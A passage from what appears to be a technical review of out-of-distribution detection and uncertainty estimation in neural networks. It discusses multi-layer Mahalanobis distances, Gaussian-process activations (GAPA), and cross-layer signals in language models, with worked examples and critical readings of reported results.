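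$$H_\ell = -\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i, \qquad \Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell-1}}{D_{\ell-1}} - \frac{H_\ell}{D_\ell}.$$

4. Keep the last hidden layer, and add the earlier layers with the largest positive drops. The standard version adds just one.
5. Join the normalized features of the chosen layers into one vector $\phi(x)$, and estimate the class averages $\mu_c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share.

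A large drop means the network has concentrated the variation within classes into fewer directions. For example, if four features vary equally, the entropy is 1.39, or 0.35 per feature. If 97% of the variance in the next layer lies in one direction and 1% in each of the other three, the entropy is 0.17, or 0.04 per feature, so the drop per feature is about 0.3.

Hossain and colleagues divide the entropy by the number of features to make layers of different widths comparable, but this overcorrects. The highest possible entropy of $D$ features is $\ln D$, so the highest value per feature is $\ln D / D$, which shrinks as layers get wider. Going from 96 equally varying features to 192 lowers it from 0.048 to 0.027, although nothing has been compressed. This doesn't affect plain vision transformers, whose layers all have the same width, but it could favor layers where a convolutional network widens.

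The joint covariance matrix is large. Two layers of 768 features give 1,536 features and about 1.2 million distinct entries. Directions with very little estimated variance are a particular problem, because the distance divides by the variance and so magnifies small errors. MM++ therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction:

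$$\Sigma_{\text{shrink}} = (1-\gamma)\,\Sigma + \gamma\,\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{D}\,I.$$

Here $D$ is the total number of joined features, $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of their variances, and a formula sets $\gamma$ from the training data. If the average variance is 1 and one direction has an estimated variance of 0.0001, the distance multiplies squared deviations in that direction by 10,000. Setting $\gamma = 0.01$ reduces this factor to about 99.

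The score is the distance to the nearest class average, and a high value marks the image as unfamiliar:

$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma_{\text{shrink}}^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

Because $\Sigma$ includes covariances between the two layers, the distance can detect a mismatch between them, just as covariances within a layer let it detect an unusual combination of features.

### Changed appearance and new classes

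Most of the tests used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Hossain and colleagues count ImageNet-V2, -C, -R and -ES as near-OOD. These mostly show ImageNet's own classes under changed conditions, such as added noise in ImageNet-C and drawings in ImageNet-R, so they are examples of covariate shift. Hossain and colleagues count NINCO's images of new classes as far-OOD, although Hofman and colleagues treat them as near-OOD. The table compares the AUROC of MM++ with that of the same kind of distance computed in the last hidden layer alone.

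| Network | Changed appearance: last layer | Changed appearance: MM++ | NINCO: last layer | NINCO: MM++ | OpenImage-O: last layer | OpenImage-O: MM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.738 | 0.789 | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| Swin-T | 0.759 | 0.806 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.931 | 0.924 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.866 | 0.870 | 0.931 | 0.934 |
| EVA02-S14 | 0.726 | 0.834 | 0.884 | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.875 |

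MM++ detected changes in appearance better on all four networks. It made little difference to detecting new classes on three of them and was clearly worse at this on the fourth, EVA02-S14. A user who wants the network to handle noise or drawings and reject only new classes would gain little from it. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether the distance is larger for images that the network misclassifies.

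In a test on ViT-B/16 with the full ImageNet as familiar data and five far-OOD collections as unfamiliar data, MM++ raised the average AUROC from 0.898 to 0.922 and lowered the FPR95 from 47% to 36%. About two-thirds of the AUROC gain came from images of surface textures. X-Mahalanobis, which adds up separate distances from all 12 layers, did better, with an AUROC of 0.943 and an FPR95 of 26%. But it fine-tunes the classifier, which took about 29 hours, while MM++ needed 55 seconds of preparation.

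Across 33 networks, the average AUROC for changed appearance rose from 0.735 to 0.760. The eight DeiT3 networks showed almost no change, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to redundant layers, much as in *Mysteries of the Deep*. On a SigLIP model, the AUROC fell from 0.719 to 0.662.

It is unclear how much the correlations between layers contribute. On ImageNet-C, the last layer of ViT-B/16 alone had an AUROC of 0.749. Adding a second layer without shrinkage raised it only to 0.761, while the full method reached 0.844. Shrinkage hardly changed the results for a single layer, so it matters mainly because the joint matrix is hard to estimate. Hossain and colleagues did not run the most direct test, setting the covariances between the layers to zero while keeping everything else the same. X-Mahalanobis, which ignores those covariances, reached 0.840 on ImageNet-C with its extra layers and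 fine-tuning.

### Averaging without correlations

Simpler combinations of layers can also work well. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) averages the features of each class in each of the last three stages of a convolutional network. For a new image, it finds the highest cosine similarity to any class average in each stage, then takes the mean of the three values. Equal weights worked better than favoring early, middle or late stages.

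On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Prototype Fusion had an average AUROC of 0.950 over five unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.927 for the next-best method. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, it scored 0.879, slightly below plain softmax confidence at 0.888. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Prototype Fusion reached 0.870 and LaREx, which measures feature density using dropout, reached 0.890. ReAct scored only 0.27 in this test, whereas Dadalto and colleagues measured 0.93 for it on a ResNet-50. The gap suggests that the network or the settings differed, so the ranking may not hold for other ResNet-50 models.

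An earlier study compared single-layer and multi-layer versions of the same detectors on medical images. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, trained networks to outline brain tumors in MRI scans. They then tested the detectors on 7,796 scans with 20 kinds of anomaly, including motion artifacts, other diseases, other types of scan and other parts of the body. To make each multi-layer version, they computed the detector's score in every convolutional layer and averaged the results. These are the AUROCs for one network:

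| Detector | One layer, all anomalies | All layers, all anomalies | One layer, other diagnoses | All layers, other diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Prototypes | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Spectrum compares the singular values of a layer's activations, which describe how activation strength is spread over directions. Averaging over all layers raised every overall result but not every individual one. For example, Spectrum's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on scans with ghosting, a faint repeated image. FRODO, which also averages Mahalanobis distances over all layers but prepares the features differently, had the best overall AUROC at 0.95. It reached only 0.86 on another network design, a drop that Lambert and colleagues attribute to feature collapse.

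The tests also included 74 tumor scans from another hospital. A detector should accept these scans because the network outlined their tumors as accurately as those in its own test scans. FRODO did not separate them from the familiar scans (AUROC 0.45), but the multi-layer version of Spectrum did, with an AUROC of 0.84, up from 0.56 with one layer. FRODO detected added noise perfectly, even though the noise lowered the overlap between the predicted and true tumor outlines only from 0.83 to 0.81.

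## Putting a Gaussian process on each activation

Most of the methods so far produce a score that is separate from the prediction. A large distance marks the airplane as unfamiliar, but the network still gives a 99.9% probability of "cat". Gaussian Process Activation (GAPA) treats the hidden activations as uncertain and calculates how uncertain this makes the output, giving a distribution over predictions from a single pass through a frozen network.

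Bayesian neural networks get such a distribution by treating the weights as uncertain. In *Activation-Level Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Morales-Álvarez, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2021) moved the uncertainty to the activations, because a network has so many weights that their distribution is hard to approximate well. Their method trains the uncertain activations together with the rest of the network. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to networks that are already trained. They extended it to larger networks, including a language model, in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026).

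### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the function's value at each input as a Gaussian random variable and specifies how strongly the values at different inputs are correlated. The mean function $m(z)$ is the best guess before we see any data, and the kernel $k(z, z')$ is the covariance between the values at $z$ and $z'$. GAPA uses the common RBF kernel,

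$$k(z, z') = c^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $c^2$ is the variance before any data, and the length scale $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

Suppose we observe the values $y$ at the points $Z$. The updated (posterior) mean and variance at a new point $z^*$ are

$$\mu(z^*) = m(z^*) + k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\bigl(y - m(Z)\bigr),$$

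$$\sigma^2(z^*) = k(z^*, z^*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

Here $k_*$ is the vector of covariances between $z^*$ and the observed points, $K$ is the matrix of covariances among the observed points, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the observation noise.

For example, if $c = 1$, $\ell = 1$ and we have one noiseless observation at 0, the variance at $z$ is $1 - e^{-z^2}$. This is 0 at the observed point, 0.22 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 2. Beyond 2 it barely rises, because it can't exceed $c^2 = 1$. The variance depends on where we observed the function but not on the observed value $y$, which appears only in the formula for the mean.

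### Keeping the original activation

GAPA puts a Gaussian process in place of a neuron's activation function $\phi$, such as ReLU or tanh. The input $z$ is the pre-activation, the weighted sum that the neuron computes before applying $\phi$. The method runs training data through the network, stores the pre-activations $Z$, and uses $\phi(Z)$ as the observed values. It also sets the prior mean to $\phi$. The term $y - m(Z)$ is then $\phi(Z) - \phi(Z) = 0$, so

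$$\mu(z^*) = \phi(z^*) \quad \text{for every } z^*.$$

The mean activation equals the frozen network's activation, and the Gaussian process adds only a variance. With a tanh neuron and the single observation at 0, the activation at $z = 2$ has mean $\tanh(2) = 0.96$ and variance 0.98. If the prior mean were zero instead, the posterior mean would be zero everywhere, and the network would no longer work.

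In the 2025 version, each neuron in the first hidden layer has its own one-dimensional process, which uses only that neuron's pre-activations. The method therefore misses the same inputs as a range check, including the distant airplane in the toy classifier, for which all three variances are small.

The 2026 version measures distance across the whole layer. If we treat the toy activations as pre-activations, the squared distance from this airplane (1.0, 0, 0) to the typical cat (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) is 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.54. If only that cat is stored, the variance is 42% of its maximum with a length scale of 1 and 88% with a length scale of 0.5.

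Bergna and colleagues set the length scale to the median distance between training points and use it for every neuron in the layer. They set $c_i$ to the standard deviation of neuron $i$'s pre-activations. Apart from the tiny noise term, this makes every variance in the layer a fixed multiple of the same number:

$$\sigma_i^2(z) \approx c_i^2\, r(z).$$

The factor $r(z)$ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on how far the whole vector is from the stored ones. A layer with 1,000 Gaussian processes therefore provides a single distance score rather than one for each neuron.

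### Making it fast enough

An exact Gaussian process compares every stored point with every other. With 60,000 training images, the matrix $K$ has 3.6 billion entries, and the time to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of images. GAPA avoids this in two steps:

1. Before deployment, k-means clustering groups similar pre-activation vectors and replaces each group with its average. These averages are called inducing points.
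2. For each new input, a fast search finds the nearest inducing points, usually 50, and the variance formula uses only those. The matrix is then 50 by 50.

Bergna and colleagues prove that using fewer inducing points never lowers the variance, so the second step can't make the layer look more certain than the full set would. The guarantee doesn't cover the first step, because k-means averages training points and can place an inducing point where there are no training data. Suppose the training points are at −1 and 1, and k-means replaces them with one inducing point at 0. With $c = \ell = 1$, the two original points give a variance of 0.35 at 0, but the inducing point gives zero.

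### Carrying the variance to the output

The remaining layers have to turn uncertain activations into an uncertain prediction. GAPA carries a mean and a variance for each number through the network. The means follow the ordinary calculation, and the variances $v$ follow simple rules:

- In a linear layer with weights $W$, each output variance is a sum of input variances times squared weights, $v_{\text{out},i} = \sum_j W_{ij}^2\, v_{\text{in},j}$. The toy "cat" logit is 3 × (ears + pupils), so variances of 0.04 and 0.09 give 9 × 0.13 = 1.17.
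- A nonlinear function multiplies the variance by its squared slope at the mean. This is called the delta method.
- Attention, the step in which a transformer mixes information from different tokens, treats its mixing weights as known. If a token takes 80% from one token and 20% from another, both with a variance of 1, the result has a variance of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.
- RMSNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size, divides the variance by the expected squared size and multiplies it by the square of a learned factor.

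If several layers use GAPA, each adds its own variance to the variance it receives. Bergna and colleagues also worked out a rule that makes the attention weights uncertain, but under that rule the variances could grow quickly with the number of layers. They chose a simpler rule that treats the attention weights as fixed, which is faster but ignores the possibility that an unfamiliar input directs attention to the wrong tokens.

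For a classifier, the last step shrinks each mean logit $\mu_c$ according to its variance $v_c$ before applying softmax:

$$p_c \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\mu_c}{\sqrt{1 + (\pi/8)\,v_c}}\right).$$

For the first airplane, the logits are 7.5 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". If each of the three activations has a variance of 1, the logits have variances of 18 and 36, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 99.9% to 92%.

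The mean logits stay the same, but the most likely class can change. With logits of 3 and 2 and variances of 10 and 0, the formula gives 1.35 and 2, so the second class becomes the most likely. In the reported tests, accuracy matched the frozen network's.

Another option is to draw many sets of logits from their distributions and treat each set as the output of a different model. The entropy formula for ensembles then splits the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, and the epistemic part can be nonzero even for a single frozen network.

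### Correlations that GAPA keeps and drops

The 2026 version stores whole vectors of pre-activations, so it records which values occur together. But it assumes that the neurons' errors are independent and discards any correlations that later layers create. The 2025 version ignores which values occur together when it computes the variances, but its rule for linear layers, $\Sigma_{\text{out}} = W \Sigma_{\text{in}} W^\top$, keeps the covariances.

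Dropping these covariances can make the output variance too large or too small. Suppose one activation with a variance of 1 feeds two neurons that copy it. If the next layer subtracts the copies, the result is always zero, but GAPA gives it a variance of 2. If the next layer adds them, the true variance is 4, but GAPA again gives 2. Similarly, an error that raises every logit equally doesn't affect the softmax, but GAPA treats it as separate errors in each class.

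Keeping all the covariances would take too much memory. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) estimate that a typical transformer would need about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much memory for its activations, in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*. They also drop the covariances when they propagate variances through networks that have a distribution over each weight. To correct the resulting errors, which build up with depth, they multiply the variance at key layers by factors fitted on held-out data.

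Their experiments also raise a question about GAPA's main claimed advantage, the unchanged mean. Streamlining, an earlier method, uses linear approximations such as the delta method, which leave the mean activations unchanged even though the true mean changes. If a ReLU's input is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its average output is 0.40, but the delta method gives 0. Wieczorek and colleagues calculate the mean and variance after each activation function exactly, assuming Gaussian inputs, and use a better approximation for normalization layers.

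They then measured what share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate below 0.5%. On a visual reasoning task, it was 8.5% when they ignored the uncertainty, 8.2% with Streamlining and 14.6% with their method. GAPA might behave differently because its variance comes from activations instead of weights, but Bergna and colleagues did not run this kind of test.

### Far from the training data

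Uncertainty about weights and uncertainty about activations also behave differently at extreme inputs. Suppose a logit equals one activation times a weight with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the competing logit stays at 0. An activation of $a$ then gives the logit a mean of $3a$ and a standard deviation of $2a$. Both grow in proportion to $a$, so the adjusted confidence levels off at 92%.

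Under GAPA, the weight is fixed and the activation's variance cannot exceed $c^2$. With $c = 1$, the logit's standard deviation is at most 3, while its mean still grows with $a$. At $a = 250$, the logit is 750 ± 3 and the confidence is nearly 100%. Sampled logits would all favor the same class, so the epistemic part of the entropy would be zero.

GAPA therefore doesn't remove the problem that Hein and colleagues proved ReLU networks have. It can lower confidence at moderate distances from the training data, but if an input is scaled up far enough, the growing logits outweigh the bounded variance. Tanh networks avoid this problem because their activations are bounded.

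### Regression results

The main alternatives in both papers are Laplace approximations, which fit a Gaussian around the trained weights using the curvature of the training loss. The last-layer version does this only for the final layer. VaLLA, a variational version, fits an approximate distribution by optimization.

The 2026 tests used flight delays (Airline), song release years (Year) and taxi rides (Taxi). The table shows the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predicted distribution gives more probability to the true value:

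| Method | Airline | Year | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 5.121 | 3.673 | 3.775 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 5.127 | 3.648 | 3.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.102 | 3.689 | 3.849 |
| Ensemble | 5.053 | 3.639 | 3.631 |
| VaLLA | 4.965 | 3.485 | 3.232 |
| GAPA | 4.946 | 3.470 | 3.112 |

GAPA had the best result on all three. On the taxi data, its typical density at the true value was about 13% higher than VaLLA's. On the same data, it did worse than both the frozen network and the ensemble on the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the average absolute error to whole distributions. GAPA scored 4.04, the frozen network 3.76 and the ensemble 3.38 (lower is better).

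It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the Gaussian processes. For regression, Bergna and colleagues also train a small network on the labels to predict the noise in each answer, and add its prediction to GAPA's variance. This network could account for much of the improvement, but they don't report results for it alone.

The 2025 version has a similar complication in its stronger variant, GAPA-Variational, which adjusts the Gaussian processes to make the true labels more likely. This training widens the distribution wherever the network's errors are large, so the variance can reflect noise in the data as well as lack of knowledge. GAPA-Variational beat all the Laplace methods on the taxi data, with a negative log-likelihood of 3.268 compared with 3.280 for VaLLA, but VaLLA did better by this measure on the other two datasets.

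### Classification and segmentation

For classification, Bergna and colleagues trained small tanh networks on MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing, and used each dataset as unfamiliar data for the network trained on the other. The AUROCs below use the epistemic part of the entropy where a method provides one. The times are for the digit network, and preparation time excludes network training.

| Method | Trained on digits | Trained on clothing | Preparation | Test time |
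|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 0.919 | 0.821 | none | 1.2 s |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.924 | 0.716 | 42 s | 4.6 s |
| Laplace, all layers | 0.971 | 0.970 | 130 s | 2.9 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.944 | 0.911 | none | 4.3 s |
| Ensemble | 0.962 | 0.938 | none | 11.9 s |
| Feature density | 0.919 | 0.983 | 202 s | 8.2 s |
| GAPA | 0.976 | 0.993 | 92 s | 2.1 s |

GAPA detected the unfamiliar images best and took less than twice as long as the frozen network. A slower variant, GAPA-Full, reached 0.983 and 0.997, but the paper doesn't define this variant. Digits and clothing are also easy to tell apart.

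GAPA made calibration worse on familiar digits, raising the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The gap is 4.9 points in a supplementary table that should contain the same results, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

The next test used four pretrained ResNets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar data. GAPA raised the AUROC on every network, for example from 0.885 to 0.931 on ResNet-44 and from 0.924 to 0.953 on ResNet-56. VaLLA did better on three of the four, reaching 0.960 on ResNet-56, but on that network it took more than seven hours to prepare and about six minutes to run, compared with 10 seconds and 3.3 seconds for GAPA. Last-layer Laplace reached 0.934 in 1.2 seconds.

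This comparison left out nearest-neighbor detectors, the methods most similar to GAPA. Dadalto and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.949 for nearest neighbors on the same pair of datasets, about the same as GAPA's best result, though they used a different ResNet.

Experiments with GAPA's settings also suggest that a simple distance accounts for most of its AUROC. With only one neighbor, the layer's variance depends solely on the distance to the nearest inducing point, and the AUROC on the digit network was 0.950, compared with 0.963 with 500 neighbors. The extra neighbors helped calibration more, reducing the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 6.2 points to 1.5.

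The choice of layer involved a trade-off between detection and prediction quality. In a four-layer digit network, GAPA in the last layer gave the best single-layer AUROC, 0.951, but raised the negative log-likelihood to 0.117. In the third layer, the AUROC was 0.933 and the negative log-likelihood was 0.068. Using all four layers gave an AUROC of 0.953 and a negative log-likelihood of 0.142, so the added variance worsened predictions on familiar images with almost no gain in detection.

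The segmentation experiment is only a demonstration. Bergna and colleagues used a network that labels each pixel of a pet photograph as background, pet or outline, and applied GAPA to a vector of 64 numbers in the middle of the network. In three example images, uncertainty was high where the network made mistakes, but they didn't measure whether this holds across a whole dataset. Since GAPA adds one distance score per image here, the differences between pixels must come from the later layers. The uncertainty maps may partly show where two labels are nearly tied, as they often are along an outline.

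### Is the variance epistemic?

In some ways, GAPA's variance behaves as epistemic uncertainty should. It is low near the training data and rises with distance, and adding a data point never increases it. The 2026 version also keeps label noise out of the variance, apart from the noise network used for regression.

But we know the activation function exactly, so we know that tanh(2) is 0.96 whether or not a training image ever produced a pre-activation of 2. We may not know whether the later layers respond sensibly to that activation. GAPA represents this uncertainty with a made-up uncertainty about tanh, and treats all the weights that determine the response as known.

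The variance also does not depend on whether the network has learned the right answer. For a given network and set of stored points, it is the same whether nearby training points had correct or random labels. We could lower the variance for airplanes by running airplane photographs through the cat-and-dog classifier and storing their pre-activations. This would not change the classifier's weights, so it would have learned nothing new about airplanes.

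The size of the variance also depends on the kernel. Halving the length scale more than doubled the toy airplane's variance, with the same data and network. The 2025 version uses the 25th percentile of the distances between inducing points as its starting length scale, and the 2026 version uses the median distance between training points. Both rules are convenient, but neither is based on how quickly the network's predictions become unreliable. No choice of kernel will help if feature collapse has given an unfamiliar input ordinary activations.

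### A language model with a borrowed reference text

The experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, shows why this matters. Bergna and colleagues stored pre-activations from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then tested whether GAPA could distinguish new WikiText passages from those in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For each token position, they drew 512 sets of logits for the 512 most likely tokens, computed the epistemic part of the entropy, and averaged it over the passage.

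Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance. GAPA on a late layer did better than the entropy of the model's own predictions once it had about 1,000 inducing points. This held even when the logits were rescaled by the factor that worked best on the test data, which gave the entropy an unfair advantage. GAPA worked best on late layers and noticeably worse in the middle of the network.

However, Llama's training data probably included a lot of web text, and Bergna and colleagues acknowledge that OpenWebText is most likely not out-of-distribution for the model. It is unfamiliar only compared with the stored WikiText passages. If they had stored OpenWebText instead, the Wikipedia articles would probably have looked unfamiliar. The experiment shows that GAPA can distinguish two sources of text, but not that the model has learned less about one of them. They also didn't test whether the variance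 was higher when the model gave wrong answers.

A larger and more varied reference collection would help, but it has to fit in memory. Bergna and colleagues name this as GAPA's main limitation. They recorded about 12 million pre-activation vectors per layer. At 3,072 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, storing all of a layer's vectors would take about 74 gigabytes, while 100,000 inducing points take 0.6 gigabytes. Most users of a pretrained language model also don't have its training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Wang and Ji, 2024) needs no reference data because it estimates epistemic uncertainty from the network's gradients.

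## Cross-layer signals in language models

GAPA's uncertainty for a language model depended on which reference text Bergna and colleagues stored. Other researchers have looked for a signal in how the hidden states change from one layer to the next. Some of these methods still need a reference text, and they introduce a new problem, since a score can rank unfamiliar texts as more familiar than ordinary ones.

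### One vector per token, in every layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a text of 100 tokens produces about 13 million activations. A typical image classifier ends with one vector for the whole image, but a language model ends with one per token, so a detector has to pick a token or average over several.

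The vectors for one token also form a running sum. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, contrasts this with ordinary feed-forward networks, in which each layer replaces the output of the one before. A transformer layer adds to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention step and $m_\ell$ from its feed-forward step. The running sum is called the residual stream. ResNets also have residual connections, but they change the number of channels several times along the way, so no single sum runs through the whole network.

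Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running sum, so neighboring layers resemble each other by construction. If a token's vector is (10, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 1), the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.995, even though the addition is perpendicular to the old vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, the additions become much smaller relative to the running sum around the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers, according to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). Close agreement between late layers is normal, so a detector has to look for unusually high or low agreement.

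*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the state after any layer as the initial vector plus all the updates so far, and notes that later components read only this total. If one layer adds 0.5 to an activation and a later layer subtracts 0.5, the final value is the same as if neither had changed it, so the last vector alone cannot show that the changes occurred. Comparing activations across layers can reveal them.

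### What counts as unseen text

There is no simple check for what a model trained on a large part of the internet has not seen, especially if its developer has not published the training data. With CIFAR-10, by contrast, anyone can check that there is no class for house numbers. *OODBench* (2026) describes a related problem for vision-language models, which have no fixed list of classes, so a benchmark can't create unfamiliar images simply by choosing a class that isn't on it.

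Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the problem by training a small model from scratch on text they knew, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4 called TinyStories. These stories should contain essentially no typos, so any word with a typo should be new to the model. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens.

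To measure the model's response, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For a vector $x$, it computes

$$z = \max(0, Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = Dz,$$

where $z$ contains the strengths of the features and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of $x$. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero. Here the dictionary had 4,096 features for vectors of 512 numbers.

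When every word contained a typo, the sixth layer activated nearly 30% more distinct features on average than for clean text. Suresh and colleagues combined the reconstruction error with the rarity of the active features in one score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error in training and $p_i$ is the share of training examples that activate feature $i$. A feature with a strength of 1 adds 4.6 to the score if it is active in 1% of the examples, and nothing if it is active in half of them.

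They also added typos to exam questions for Llama 3.1 8B. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose. The typos made the questions harder for Llama, and the rise in active features shows that its hidden states changed. But neither result shows that the text was unlike Llama's training data, which almost certainly contained many typos.

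*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) judges whether an input is unfamiliar by comparing it with reference texts chosen for a particular use, not with the model's pretraining data. This is practical for a bank that wants its chatbot to decline requests unrelated to banking. But a text can differ from the reference texts, as it can from GAPA's stored Wikipedia passages, and still be familiar to the model.

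### Agreement between layers and wrong answers

Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, do not need to define unfamiliar text, because they predict whether the model's answer is wrong. Their method needs one pass through a frozen model:

1. At a token relevant to the answer, record the activations of each layer after its feed-forward step.
2. Apply softmax to each layer's activations, which gives shares $p_\ell$. These shares are only a way to compare layers, and they are not predictions of the next token.
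3. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$, which Ponde and colleagues also used on activation shares, for every ordered pair of layers $i$ and $j$.
4. Pass the resulting table to a classifier, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

The classifier is LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Badash and colleagues train it on questions whose answers they have already marked as right or wrong.

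Suppose each layer has two activations, which a softmax converts into shares that sum to 1. If the activations are 2.2 and 0 in one layer, the shares are about 0.9 and 0.1. If they are equal in another layer, both shares are 0.5. The KL divergence is about 0.37 from the first layer to the second and 0.51 in the other direction.

The comparison also depends on the size of the activations. Doubling the first layer's activations to 4.4 and 0 changes the shares to about 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence from the original layer to the doubled one is 0.13, although both vectors point in the same direction. The divergences in the table therefore reflect both changes in what the layers represent and changes in the size of their activations.

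For Llama 3.1 8B, the table has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, compared with 4,096 numbers in one hidden vector. The main baseline was a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict whether an answer is correct directly from a hidden vector. Badash and colleagues compared the two on tasks including trivia, multi-step questions, school mathematics and exam questions. They trained on one dataset and tested on either new questions from it or a different dataset.

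They measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision over all thresholds, and a version of the Brier score. The Brier loss is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They subtract this loss from 1, so higher is better. The table shows the average advantage of the layer comparison over the probe, in percentage points:

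| Model | Same dataset, AUPRC | Same dataset, Brier | Different dataset, AUPRC | Different dataset, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.8 | +4.9 | +2.9 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −1.4 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.7 | +3.4 | +1.4 | +4.3 |

The probe ranked answers slightly better than the layer comparison when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, the layer comparison did slightly better, perhaps because a probe can learn details of a hidden vector that matter only for one task. These gains are averages over many pairs of datasets.

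The Brier gains look larger but are harder to interpret. Badash and colleagues also trained both methods on the full Qwen3 model and tested them on a compressed copy with 4-bit weights. The average Brier scores were 0.37 for the layer comparison and 0.32 for the probe. Under the stated definition, a method that always answered "50%" would score 0.75. Either both methods gave very poor probabilities after compression, or the reported scores were calculated using a different definition.

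In the compression test, the layer comparison had an AUPRC of 0.820 and the probe had 0.800. Nearly all of this difference came from mathematics and the exam questions. The probe was better on film facts, and the two methods were almost equal on both pronoun tasks.

On Mistral 7B, the layer comparison did better than ACT-ViT, which reads activations from all layers and tokens, on multi-step questions (AUPRC of 0.73 versus 0.54) but worse on trivia (0.55 versus 0.83). In each case, both methods were trained and tested on the same dataset. The layer comparison's smaller table evidently loses information that helps on some tasks.

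The classifier relied mainly on pairs of nearby layers in Mistral, but also on distant pairs in Qwen3. Replacing the divergence with a symmetric measure changed the results little in most tests, so the amount of disagreement between layers seems to matter more than the direction of the comparison.

A model can give a wrong answer for reasons other than missing knowledge. Some of the multi-step questions came with paragraphs that contained the necessary facts, so an error there could come from misreading them. The WinoBias sentences test whether gender stereotypes lead the model to choose the wrong person, which can happen even if it knows the relevant words and grammar. The scoring compares strings, so it may also reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

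A model that doesn't know the answer to a two-choice question will still guess correctly about half the time, and the classifier will learn to treat those guesses as successes. Badash and colleagues acknowledge that their table cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Their method also needs labelled answers, and they currently train a separate classifier for each task.

### Transitions between SAE features

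One method uses SAE features to compare layers without labelled answers. Using only texts from the familiar domain, it learns which features in one layer usually occur with which features in the next. An unusual combination in a new text then suggests that the text comes from outside that domain.

The method first keeps only the strongest features in each layer and marks them as active, ignoring their exact strengths. It then counts how often each active feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ occurs with each active feature $j$ in the next layer. With a smoothing constant of 1, the estimated transition probability is

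$$p_\ell(j\,|\,i) = \frac{n_\ell(i,j) + 1}{\sum_k \bigl(n_\ell(i,k) + 1\bigr)},$$

where $n_\ell(i,j)$ is the count and the sum covers all candidate features in the next layer. The surprise of a transition is $-\log p_\ell(j\,|\,i)$. A text's score combines the surprises of its active pairs through the network, and a high score marks it as unfamiliar.

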